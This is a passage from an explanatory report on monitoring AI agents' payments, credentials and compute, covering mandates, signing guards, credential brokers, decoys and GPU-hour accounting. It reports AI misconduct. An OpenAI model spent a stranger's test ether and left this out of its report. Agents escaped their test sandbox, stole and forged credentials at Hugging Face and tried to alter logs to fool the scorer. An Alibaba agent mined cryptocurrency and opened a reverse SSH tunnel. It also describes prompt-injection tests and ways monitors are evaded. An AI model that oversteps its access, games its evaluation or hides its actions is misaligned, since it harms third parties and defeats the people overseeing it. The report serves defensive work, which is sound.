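The judges in Ray's tests had to work out from a short instruction whether a request was legitimate. A payment is easier to check if the user has already stated what the agent may buy, in a form that software can compare with the payment. A mandate is a digitally signed statement of this kind. The signature shows who issued the mandate and reveals any later change to it.

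Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for creating and exchanging such records. Mao and colleagues describe it as a layer on top of existing payment systems, both conventional and blockchain-based. It lets agents negotiate over a machine-readable description of a payment before they commit to it. As of early 2026, AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation, so a shop could not yet expect every agent to have a mandate.

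### From the instruction to the receipt

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

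Luitel proposes a design that would supply the link. AP2's records already cover part of it, because they can show the limits the user approved and the information each participant received. For the shop's $180 purchase, the design would work roughly as follows.

1. **Instruction.** The owner tells worker A to buy one set of photographs from a named seller for at most $180.
2. **Mandate.** The company that provides the agent turns the sentence into limits on the payee, item, amount and time. The owner reads and approves them. The provider then signs a record that ties the limits to the owner's account, to A and to a random task reference. It also keeps the original sentence, in case the limits misstate it.
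3. **Checkout.** A presents the mandate with its order. The seller verifies the signature and compares the order with the limits before accepting it.
4. **Settlement.** The payment service moves the money and stores the same task reference with the charge.
5. **Receipt.** The seller records the agent, the rule it checked, the time and the outcome. The owner gets a plain-language account of what A did.

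Each step gives someone a chance to notice a different mismatch:

| Step | What a check can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Owner approves the mandate | Limits that misstate the instruction | Anything the agent does later |
| Seller checks the order | Wrong item, price above the limit | Fraud by the seller; the same mandate used at another shop |
| Payment service checks the charge | Wrong payee, wrong amount, a mandate used twice | Wrong item, if it receives only a total |
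| Owner compares receipts with the bank statement | Charges without a mandate, a total above the grant | Nothing on the statement, but the money has already gone |

To detect a replay, in which someone presents a used mandate again, the payment service has to keep a record of the mandates it has already settled. It also has to distinguish a replay from a legitimate retry sent because the first reply was lost.

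Several purchases can each match a mandate and together exceed the grant, because a single mandate does not record the cumulative total. Preventing this still requires a shared ledger with reservations.

The item is the hardest detail to compare with the mandate, because an owner who lets an agent choose which photographs to buy can't give a product number in advance. Someone then has to judge whether the order fits a description.

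### Why the check belongs where the money moves

Luitel explains why it isn't enough for an agent provider to keep the limits to itself and promise to apply them. Many websites let an application act for a user through OAuth, a standard in which the application presents an access token. The user may have approved a token weeks ago that permits purchases. If the user tells the agent today not to buy anything and the agent tries to anyway, the retailer sees a valid token and completes the sale, because the agent provider never passed on the restriction.

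Luitel concludes that someone has to check payments against the rule where the money moves. The strongest reason is that even a payment that bypasses the gateway has to go through settlement. When A's script paid a stranger $45 directly, the gateway could not refuse the payment, but a payment service that required a mandate for every charge could have.

Luitel's design relies on the retailer to do the checking. This is a weakness because the retailer earns money from the sale and, if dishonest, can ignore the limits. It may also raise its price if the mandate shows that the owner would pay more. The payment service is better placed to check the payee and amount, but it still needs the retailer's help to check the item.

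Companies also have to agree on a format for the records and keep them. According to Luitel, AP2 doesn't specify how long they must keep the records or how anyone can retrieve them. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying delegated authority. But the bill would not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the final charge. NIST's first project on agent identity covers agents inside organisations and leaves consumers' agents for later.

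### Agents in customers' bank accounts

Banks often have no mandate to check an agent's payments against. In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that large US banks had found third-party agents operating in customers' accounts. Its reporter, Madison Mills, told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms. She also found what appeared to be agents acting without customers' authorisation, including one that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. Mills said that the agents were not hacking or draining accounts.

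The claim that agents acted independently of their instructions rests on unnamed sources at several banks, as Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* points out. The claim that banks struggle to tell authorised agents from rogue ones comes from one unnamed senior bank official who spoke to Axios, according to Mother Jones. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told CBS News that the bank had seen no unauthorised agent activity on its platforms. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, argued that most of the activity Axios described came from agents that customers had authorised. He said that using such agents might break a bank's terms but was not a cyberattack.

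The problem the official described is plausible even without a named source. A bank may recognise from the speed or pattern of clicks that software is using an account. But it can't tell from the login whether the customer asked the agent to pay a bill or only to read the balance, because that instruction stays with the agent's provider.

Several banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America, have responded by restricting access, according to Mother Jones, citing the *Financial Times*. It also reports that many banks give certain AI tools read-only access to account data. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank would not let in just any outside agent because of the risk to clients and the bank. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, expects a daily report on how many times the firm has blocked agents, according to TechRadar's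 *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. Banks are also preparing to shut down accounts quickly after an intrusion and restore them afterwards.

Read-only access blocks all payments through that connection, authorised or not, so the bank doesn't have to guess anyone's intention. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes a different approach at the brokerage Robinhood, which has special accounts for agents. These accounts keep the agent's money separate, set limits and include a kill switch, but the customer carries the risk.

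### Who bears the loss

Reports disagree about who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment the customer did not want. According to Engadget, the customer would be highly unlikely to get the money back, because sharing a login would count as voluntary under laws such as the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act. TechRadar reports that responsibility is still unclear. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks hold customers responsible for the payment once they have authorised an AI to act. None of these is a court ruling, and Painter's company has a commercial interest in stronger identity checks.

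Contracts are clearer than the law about who bears the loss. Wells Fargo's terms place it on the customer. Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI. AP2 doesn't settle who bears the loss. Its records could help a user prove that an agent broke a limit, but under terms like Wells Fargo's, the user still might not get the money back from the bank.

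A customer can also limit the possible loss in advance. Kiplinger reports Painter's advice to give the agent a separate account with a small balance. If the account has no overdraft and no link to other funds, the agent cannot lose more than the balance, regardless of the mandate's terms.

### An agent that spent someone else's cryptocurrency

An incident at OpenAI shows how an agent can make an unauthorised payment without taking anything from its own principal. It happened on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers, and it can run programs called smart contracts. Putting a contract on Ethereum requires a fee in its currency, ether, which has no market value on Sepolia.

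On 26 June 2026, during training, a research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a prototype for trading cryptocurrency, a task that included deploying contracts on Sepolia. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the company had not provided ether for the deployment fee or allowed the model to use money it found elsewhere. After failing to get free test ether, the model gained access to a stranger's account and used it to pay the fee.

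The model's recorded reasoning considered whether this was ethical, then dismissed the concern on the grounds that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and worthless, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*. Its final response did not mention the other account. OpenAI concluded that a model can act on its own judgement about harm instead of getting the account holder's permission.

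OpenAI discovered the payment only on 25 September, after expanding its internal monitoring. It withheld the amount from its report, and nobody has identified the account's owner, as Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* notes.

The stranger's account paid the fee directly and sent no ether to another wallet, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*. A balance check on the agent's account would therefore have shown zero before and after, with no unexplained credit. The shortfall was in the stranger's account, which OpenAI had no reason to monitor.

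If the model had first moved the ether into a wallet of its own, a balance check run before it spent the ether could have shown more money than the authorised inflows explained. Once the balance was back at zero, only the individual entries would have shown the credit.

The coverage rule fits this case better because it requires an authorisation for each real effect, and the effect here was a contract whose fee came from an account outside the task. A monitor could have found that contract without reading the model's reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes the assignment, which asked the model to replace placeholder addresses in the prototype with working contracts on Sepolia. The monitor could have looked up each new address on the public ledger, seen which account had paid, and compared it with the accounts OpenAI had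 supplied. OpenAI had supplied none, so payment from any account would have triggered an alert.

OpenAI says it has added safeguards to prevent live internet access in such cases. Its monitoring now covers all traffic and alerts security staff if a model obtains that access.

### Checking a transaction before and during execution

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a guard that holds the signing key for payments from an agent's own wallet. The agent can propose a transaction, but only the guard can sign it. This guard would not have stopped the Sepolia payment, because the model signed it with someone else's key.

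A check before signing applies only to the blockchain's state at that moment. The transaction executes later, and other people can change the conditions in between. A trader who sees a large purchase waiting can buy first and push up the price. The administrator of a contract can replace its code, and the issuer of a token can raise the fee it takes from each transfer. These changes, which Ghosh calls state drift, can make a harmless transaction harmful after the guard has approved it.

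Proof-Gated Signing deals with this in four steps.

1. **Simulation.** The guard runs the transaction on a private copy of the blockchain. It records how the wallet's balances change, what payees receive, and who gains permission to withdraw money.
2. **Fixed rules.** The guard refuses a transaction that sends value to an unapproved personal account, leaves an untrusted party able to withdraw from the wallet, or gives away a contract the wallet owns. It also refuses to move tokens for which it has no price.
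3. **Loss limit.** A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, looks for any price within 0.5% of the quoted one that would make the loss too large. If it finds one, the guard refuses and shows the agent the example.
4. **Conditions on the result.** The guard attaches minimum amounts that the wallet and any payee must receive. The solver first proves that every result meeting these conditions would also respect the loss limit. The wallet then runs the transaction and checks the conditions as a single operation. If any condition fails, the whole transaction is undone.

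The loss limit is a balance check in dollars:

*unexplained loss = value sent − value received − payments credited to approved payees*

In Ghosh's tests, a trade could lose at most 3% of the value traded plus $25, and losses over a session could total at most $5,000. Suppose a wallet trades $10,000 for tokens worth $9,900. The loss is $100 and the limit is $325. At the least favourable prices in the 0.5% band, the loss is about $200 and the limit about $327, so the trade passes.

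The guard then requires the wallet to receive at least 99% of the number of tokens it received in the simulation. At that minimum and the same unfavourable prices, the loss would be about $298, still under the limit. If another trader pushes the price up so far that the wallet would receive only 95% of the simulated number, the trade does not go through.

### Results of the scripted attacks

Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 ordinary. In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the attacker changed something between the check and the execution. The table compares the full guard with a simpler version without conditions on the result, and with an allowlist (a fixed list of permitted contracts, functions and recipients).

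| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Ordinary scenarios completed | Drift attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | 10 of 50 |
| Simulation and solver only | 57.9% | 97.5% | 0 of 50 |
| Full Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | 50 of 50 |

The simpler version failed against every drift attack even though its simulations were accurate. With the full guard, the wallet cancelled the transaction in 40 of the 50 cases. In the other ten, the attacker could read the conditions but found no profitable move within them. That result depended on trading fees and the 1% tolerance. In general, an attacker who can read the conditions could take up to about 1% of what the wallet was due to receive.

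The guard also has to check what the payee receives. In ten of the drift attacks, the wallet sent exactly the intended amount, so its own balance looked right, but the token's issuer had raised the transfer fee and taken 30–90% of the payment. All ten attacks succeeded when the guard did not check the payee's side. An independent audit found a related flaw in an earlier version of the guard, which counted the full amount sent as paid even if part of it went to the issuer.

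All nine attacks that the full guard failed to prevent were slow drains. An attacker's exchange took about 1.8% of each trade, below the 3% limit, and repeated this 20 to 30 times. The session limit limited the theft to $4,530–$4,760, compared with $5,700–$10,800 without a guard. But an attacker who can start a new session gets a new $5,000 limit, so a lasting cap would have to count the total across sessions.

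The session limit can also block legitimate transactions, because it counts trading costs as losses. In five longer tests with 200 legitimate transactions in all, the guard let 183 through. The session limit blocked nine, and the limit on single trades blocked four. The remaining four would have failed anyway. When market prices drifted from the fixed prices the guard used, only 155 went through.

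Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, and warns that the 93.6% does not predict how well the guard would work against real attackers. Ghosh also did not measure how often harmful drift occurs in real transactions. A check took about 0.1–0.2 seconds, and the extra network fee was about $0.10 to $3 at an ether price of $2,500.

### Twenty episodes with live agents

Ghosh also gave a wallet to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku. Each attempted the same ten tasks once, for a total of 20 episodes. Six of the tasks contained planted instructions, such as a false invoice or a request to transfer ownership of the wallet's savings contract.

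Both models ignored the false invoice and a fake exchange. Haiku reported that it had tried to follow two other planted instructions, but the software running the agent blocked those calls before they reached the guard. The only malicious transaction both models proposed was a deposit into a fake bridge, a service that claims to move money to another blockchain, and the guard refused both deposits.

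The live evidence for the guard is therefore two refusals of the same attack. Ghosh had also told the agents they were on a research test network, which may have made them more careful than usual. An allowlist also refused the fake bridge. Proof-Gated Signing refused it because money leaves the wallet and nothing comes back at once, so it would refuse a genuine bridge too. The owner would have to approve a list of genuine bridges in advance, and protection against fake ones would then depend on that list.

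### Allowlists, judges and proofs

An allowlist can stop a transfer to a stranger without simulating it, but a permitted contract can still produce a bad result. In Ghosh's tests, 40 of the 50 drift attacks used permitted contracts, and the allowlist missed all 40. It also blocked 20 legitimate trades because they involved an exchange not on the list.

Ghosh tested a language-model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The judge was given the user's task and the proposed calls. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.3% for Proof-Gated Signing on the same scenarios. The simulation could not show the danger of trading without a minimum price, but the judge detected it. It refused all five harmful trades that set no minimum price before any attacker had acted, but it also refused all five harmless trades with the same omission.

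The judge was better at recognising fake exchanges when it saw the simulation, but it was misled about a contract whose owner later replaced the code. Its approvals of that attack rose from two in five to five in five, because the simulation ran before the code was replaced and showed nothing wrong. The numbers are very small, but any reviewer who relies on a preview would be open to the same error.

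*Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires the agent to prove, before each tool call, that the call keeps to an agreed contract in every case the contract's model of the tools allows. A program called the Airlock, unrelated to the logging system of the same name, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is comparatively easy even when finding one is difficult, so this trusted program can stay small.

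In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that caps spending at €2,000, including fees, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The hotel then receives a rating of 5, and a repeat request returns the same rating. A booking for €900 at a hotel rated 8 goes through. The agency's €300 fee stays with the Airlock until the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained a visa.

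This contract can cover requirements that Ghosh's loss limit cannot express, such as the quality of a hotel or the completion of a job. But the rating comes from a language model that both sides chose when they signed, and the contract treats its answer as true. If a misleading review causes that model to give a poor hotel an 8, the proof will still be valid.

The proof also depends on an accurate description of each tool. Ghosh's wallet measures the amount that arrived and cancels the transaction if it is too low, but a hotel booking may have no automatic reversal. If the description rules out charges above the quoted price and the hotel later adds a fee, the family can exceed its €2,000 budget even though the Airlock checked every proof correctly.

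## Tracking credentials and newly acquired access

If a thief copies worker B's cloud key, B's copy still works and the shop's key count doesn't change. The monitor therefore has to track each key from when the cloud provider creates it until it stops working. It also has to track access that agents gain during a task, such as the login for a newly rented server.

### Four events to record

| Event | What to record | What should raise an alert |
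|---|---|---|
| Issue | Who asked for the credential, under which grant, what it permits, when it expires | A credential with no grant behind it |
| Delegation | Which agent passed it on, to whom, with what limits | A recipient the owner did not name, or wider permissions than the giver had |
| Use | Which agent, from which machine, for which task | An unknown machine, or a request that no task explains |
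| Revocation | Who withdrew it, and when the service stopped accepting it | Any successful use afterwards |

None of these records shows when a key is copied. If someone copies B's key on Monday and first uses it on Friday, the earliest sign is Friday's request. That request stands out if it comes from a machine the shop doesn't own. But if a prompt injection makes B use its own key for an attacker, the request comes from the expected agent, machine and key. The shop can then detect the misuse only by comparing the request with B's task, for example when B asks for a tenth server but needs only one.

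### Credentials in the Hugging Face breach

A large break-in in July 2026 shows what agents can do with stolen credentials and which records reveal it. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

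The agents first took credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet. On 10 July, one agent found 14 of them in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could change files, and posted the credentials on an improvised message board for other agents. From 11 July, agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's own systems, including its cloud accounts, code repositories, private network and internal messaging.

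Hugging Face first detected the break-in from a combination of security signals, which its software sorts using a language model, SecurityBrief UK reports. The company then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events, partly to identify which credentials the intruder had touched. It revoked and replaced those credentials and began replacing others as a precaution, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

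On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests concerning identities on the company's internal systems. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an account at another company. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its responsibility through this request. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

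Checking records of new accounts could have exposed the agents much earlier. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the server that supplied OpenAI's test environments with software, and created two administrator accounts there. Staff found evidence of an unauthorised account only on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable. By 20 July, they had 22 unauthorised accounts to remove. A system that checked every administrator account for a matching approval could have raised an alert within minutes on 26 June, even if nobody knew how the agents had got in. Staff would still have had to act on the alert. When a different alert led them to the agents' activity on 27 June, the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

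OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining how the agents had behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, says that agents tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scorer would accept their cheating. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. If so, the evidence survived because the agents could not write to those logs.

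### Tokens that expire soon and permit little

An owner can limit the damage from theft by giving agents tokens that expire quickly and permit only a few kinds of request. A thief can use a 15-minute token for 15 minutes at most, and for about half that on average if the theft happens at a random moment. The 14 credentials in the public dataset still worked when an agent found them, but 15-minute tokens would probably have expired long before.

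The breach also gives some evidence for narrow permissions, though restricting one credential doesn't help much if an agent can reach a more powerful one. One agent took temporary credentials from a Hugging Face server and could use them to read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent used a different credential from a compromised server to read a further secret, which let it list about 54 destinations in the company's computing network.

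A token's expiry stops further requests but doesn't undo earlier ones. If a thief uses a stolen token to start a server just before it expires, the server keeps running. An administrator account created with a short-lived token can last for months. The monitor therefore has to check what each token created as well as when it expired.

Short lifetimes also fail if someone steals the key that signs the tokens. A service accepts any token with a valid signature, so whoever holds the signing key can make a new token each time the old one expires. The agents obtained such a key for OpenAI's software server. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found the key material that earlier agents had left in storage and made themselves a new administrator token. After a theft like this, the owner has to replace the signing key, because revoking individual tokens is not enough.

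### A broker that keeps the secret

A credential broker keeps the real key outside the agent's reach and gives the agent a handle, a name for the key that works only at the broker. To start a server, B sends the broker its handle and the request details. The broker checks which agent sent the request and whether the grant covers it. It then adds the real key, sends the request to the cloud provider and returns the result without the key.

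With a broker, the leak on the help forum would have been harmless, because B's summary could have included only the handle, and a stranger who copied it could not have logged in to the broker as B.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) includes a broker of this kind, separate from its budget ledger. Zhu and Wang tested it only with dummy credentials and programs on a local machine. Ghosh's wallet guard is similar because it kept the signing key and refused both deposits into the fake bridge. These tests show that an agent can work without holding the secret, but neither measured how many thefts a broker would prevent in a working company.

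A broker stops an agent from copying a key but not from misusing it. If an injected instruction makes B request a server that its grant allows, the broker will start the server. A broker also needs stronger protection than the machines its agents run on, because it holds many keys and is therefore an attractive target. During the activity on 19 July, agents gained access to login tokens for the service where OpenAI stored secrets.

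### Matching the issuer's log with the gateway's

If every request made with B's key goes through the gateway, each use recorded in the cloud provider's log should match one entry in the gateway's log. This is the coverage rule applied to credentials. The issuer, the service that creates the credential, can also list the tokens it has issued and revoked.

| What the logs show | Possible explanation |
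|---|---|
| The provider logged a use that the gateway did not forward | Someone has a copy of the key, or an agent bypassed the gateway |
| The gateway forwarded a request that the provider did not log | The request failed, or the provider's log is late |
| Someone used a token that the issuer has no record of issuing | Someone forged the token, or the issuer's log is incomplete |
| Someone used a token after the issuer revoked it | The service has not yet learned of the revocation |

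The monitor should match requests one by one, because errors can cancel out in the totals. If two requests fail before they reach the provider and a thief makes two others, both logs show the same number of requests.

Requests, like payments, are easiest to match if both logs contain the same identifier. Without a shared identifier, a thief's request may resemble a real one sent at the same moment. The monitor also has to wait for late entries before it raises an alarm, which gives the thief more time.

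The issuer's list should expose the forged administrator token, because the agents made it themselves instead of requesting it. But the agents had administrator rights on the server that accepted the token, so they might have been able to alter records stored there. A copy of the log on another system would be safer.

The match between the two companies' lists of stolen credentials on 20 July shows that such comparisons can be very informative. But investigators compared the lists by hand, a week after the theft, so the match doesn't show how many false alarms an automatic comparison would produce.

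### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks like a real key but gives access to nothing valuable, and no agent has a legitimate reason to use it. The service that issued it raises an alarm as soon as anyone tries it. This works even if the owner doesn't know how the thief got in or what normal use looks like.

Suppose B's settings file contains one real cloud key and three decoys that look the same. A thief who picks one at random sets off the alarm three times in four, and a thief who tests all four always does. But B has to know which key is real, so an attacker who controls B can find out too. A broker solves this by holding the real key, so that every key in B's files can be a decoy.

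The agents in the Hugging Face breach tested credentials they found and shared working ones with each other. A decoy among those credentials might have raised an alarm on 10 July, before the first theft of Hugging Face's production credentials, but nobody knows whether the agents would have recognised it as a decoy. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, but its report gives no results.

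A decoy key cannot detect the theft of a real key if the thief never tries the decoy. It may also cause false alarms if security software tests every key it finds. Strangers will also try a decoy left in a public place, so an alarm from it reveals little about the owner's agents. A decoy is more informative if it is in a private file that only one agent can read, because its use then suggests that someone has read that file.

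### Quarantine for newly acquired access

These controls apply to credentials the owner already knows about, but an agent can also obtain new ones. It may rent a server, open an account or hire another agent, and each brings access that nobody has checked. Zhu and Wang call this problem the "post-fulfillment activation gap". The owner may have authorised the purchase without agreeing to everything the delivered item can do.

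Their design has six steps:

*propose → reserve → dispatch → quarantine → resolve → activate*

Suppose the shop's owner allows the procurement agent to spend $20 on one isolated server that can only read data.

1. **Propose.** The agent asks to buy the server. The monitor checks the provider, the purpose and the expected result against the grant. Approval at this step allows the order but not the use of whatever arrives.
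2. **Reserve.** The ledger sets aside the $20.
3. **Dispatch.** The broker saves the order and then sends it with a fixed identifier, so that a retry doesn't buy a second server.
4. **Quarantine.** The broker keeps the delivered resource where the agent can't use it. A password stays in the broker's vault, and a server stays switched off or cut off from the network.
5. **Resolve.** Software asks the provider what the resource can actually do, including which data it can reach and whether it can pass its access on. If a detail is missing, the software assumes the most powerful value the resource could have. If it can't establish such a maximum, the resource stays in quarantine.
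6. **Activate.** The monitor checks the new resource together with everything the agents already have. If the whole collection is within the owner's limits, the broker records the activation and gives the agent a handle.

The monitor has to check all of an agent's permissions together because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. For example, an owner might let an agent either read private data or publish on the internet, but not both. A monitor that checked each permission separately would allow both. ChainCaps addresses this danger by attaching limits to the data, while Zhu and Wang limit which kinds of access an agent may hold at the same time.

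Even after activation, each protected action needs its own single-use permit, which the broker issues and then checks again when the action takes effect. If the owner revokes the server between the two checks, the action fails.

### Three purchases that pass the payment checks

In Zhu and Wang's first case, the agent orders the $20 server and the provider delivers it with an administrator credential and access to outside networks. The price, payee, mandate and receipt are all correct, so the balance check and the budget bound both hold. The problem appears only at the resolve step, when the software reads the server's actual permissions. The monitor then does not activate the server. The ledger shows that the shop has paid for and received the server but that no agent can use it.

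In the second case, the owner allows one active worker, but the agent registers under four names and obtains four free workers. A spending limit can't stop this because no money moves. The monitor has to detect that the same party controls all four names. It can then activate one worker and refuse the other three. Grants from the same issuer to the same controlling party under the same policy version share one total, so a new grant number doesn't reset the count.

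In the third case, the owner allows one active credential. The agent buys one, gets a refund and buys another. The account shows the cost of only one purchase, but both credentials may work. Zhu and Wang therefore record payment, delivery and access separately, so an entry can show that a refunded credential is still active. That credential still counts towards the limit until the provider proves that it no longer works or a permanent block prevents its use. It is not enough for the agent to say that it has deleted its copy.

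### Why transaction records cannot decide

Zhu and Wang prove that reading the payment records more carefully would not solve the first case. The records they consider contain the caller, service, amount, requested permission, mandate, item description and receipt. Suppose two orders produce identical records, but one delivers a read-only server, which the owner's limits allow, and the other delivers a server with administrator rights, which they forbid. A monitor that uses only these records cannot distinguish the two orders.

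A monitor that can read only the records must either approve both orders, which activates a server with administrator rights, or refuse both, which blocks the server the owner wanted. The argument has the same form as Zhao's proof about an agent's log, and the solution is also to add evidence from outside the record. The monitor can inspect the delivered server, or the provider can guarantee a limit on the server's permissions in advance.

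Cloud providers already separate some of these decisions. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has separate permissions for starting a server and for giving it a particular role, and Google Cloud has a similar rule. An owner who uses these settings well can prevent part of the first case without the new design. But the settings apply within one provider, and they don't count free workers or refunded credentials across several providers.

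### What the tests cover

Zhu and Wang ran scripted sequences of events through a reference version of the design. The software accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The unsafe sequences covered eight kinds of violation for each of five resources: paid services, usage quotas, computing environments, credentials and new agents. The software rejected five at delivery, 25 at activation and ten at use. A separately written checker gave the same result for all 60 sequences.

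Zhu and Wang also tried six simpler checks, such as looking only at the amount or the mandate. Each accepted all 60 sequences, including the 40 unsafe ones. They had designed the sequences to pass these checks, so the result shows that such checks can miss unsafe sequences but doesn't measure how often existing products fail.

A further test connected parts of two real agent programs, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini command-line tool, to isolated programs on a local computer. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. The test did not use a language model to choose the actions or involve an outside provider. The median time for a complete sequence was about two milliseconds of computing, excluding permanent storage, networks and the provider's response.

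The perfect scores therefore show that the software followed its rules in the cases its designers had foreseen. For the wider guarantee, Zhu and Wang rely on a proof with 11 assumptions. The most demanding concern what the broker can see:

- Every order, delivered resource and protected action has to pass through it. If a provider displays a new password in the agent's own browser, quarantine has already failed.
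- The provider's information has to be genuine and cover every permission that matters. A hidden administrator right would make a dangerous server look safe.
- The monitor has to recognise when different names belong to the same party. If it can't, an agent could obtain the four free workers after all.
- The final check, the use of the permit and the action itself have to happen as one step. Otherwise, the owner could revoke access after the check and the action would still go ahead.

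Several of the other assumptions, such as unforgeable grants and a database that survives crashes, also apply to Zhu and Wang's budget ledger.

Current standards supply little of the information the design needs. Zhu and Wang checked 32 published specifications and other public records, including parts of AP2, for 39 details that the monitor uses to activate a resource. Of the resulting 1,248 entries, 1,230 were missing. Some of these details have to come from the owner's own systems, but an organization using the design would also need each provider to report what its servers and credentials can actually do.

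## Accounting for compute and paid model usage

A server can pass every check when an agent buys it and still be used for the wrong work. For example, while a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training ROME, the agent behind the firewall alerts mentioned earlier, ROME used some of its training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Mining means running long calculations in return for new coins.

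### How the developers traced the mining

ROME's training included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. In each attempt, or episode, the agent could run code in a sandbox. The developers released their report, *Let It Flow*, on 31 December 2025 and revised it on 4 January 2026. It covers the incident in a short passage on safety data.

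Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from a team's training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or an outside intruder. Both were plausible because a firewall alert usually doesn't show who started the program behind a connection.

The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The developers then compared the alert times with their system records and the traces of the training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the calls that led to the traffic.

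The logs are stronger evidence than the matching times. The team's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so an alert could easily coincide with some episode by chance. A logged command that would produce the flagged connection is much less likely to be a coincidence. The developers say they found such commands but do not quote them, so readers can't check the match.

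The most striking instance, according to the developers, was a reverse SSH tunnel that the agent opened to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control a remote computer over an encrypted connection. In a reverse tunnel, the machine inside the network opens the connection and the outside computer sends commands back through it, which bypasses a firewall that blocks only incoming connections. No task prompt asked for tunnelling or mining, and the agent needed neither to complete its tasks.

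The developers responded by changing the training data. They sorted the unsafe behaviour in their logs into categories and built tasks with hidden hazards, such as an opportunity to modify protected system files as a shortcut. They then generated example runs without unsafe behaviour for later training. *Let It Flow* describes no change to the firewall or the sandbox and gives no result showing that the mining stopped. It also does not report how many GPU-hours the agent diverted, for how long, or which currency it mined.

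### What the press added

The incident drew wide attention in March 2026, after the head of another AI company pointed out the passage on X. Some articles attributed motives to the agent. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* described the mining as a "side hustle". The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) said the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presented mining as a way to achieve a high score. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* stayed closer to the original but also suggested that rewards had encouraged the behaviour.

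The developers describe the actions only as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. They present no evidence that mining raised the agent's score or that the agent wanted money.

Two other reporting errors matter more for monitoring. Live Science wrote that the behaviour did not appear in training, but the alerts came from the training servers while training was running. The developers had written only that the firewall flagged the problem before it showed in their training curves. Axios and Live Science also reported that the team tightened the agent's restrictions, but the developers' passage describes only new tests and training data.

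### Balancing the GPU-hours

The firewall could detect the mining because it produced network traffic. A balance check on GPU-hours doesn't depend on traffic. Suppose a company runs ten GPUs for 24 hours, which provides 240 GPU-hours. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to GPUs, has recorded 200 GPU-hours of jobs. The GPUs were therefore free for 40 hours in total, but their meters show only 28 idle hours:

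*240 − 200 − 28 = 12 unexplained GPU-hours*

For those 12 hours, a GPU was busy although the scheduler had not assigned it a job. As with money, the figures have to come from separate records, so the monitor can't calculate idle time by subtracting the job hours from 240. It should count idle time only on GPUs with no assigned job, because the 200 job hours already include pauses within jobs.

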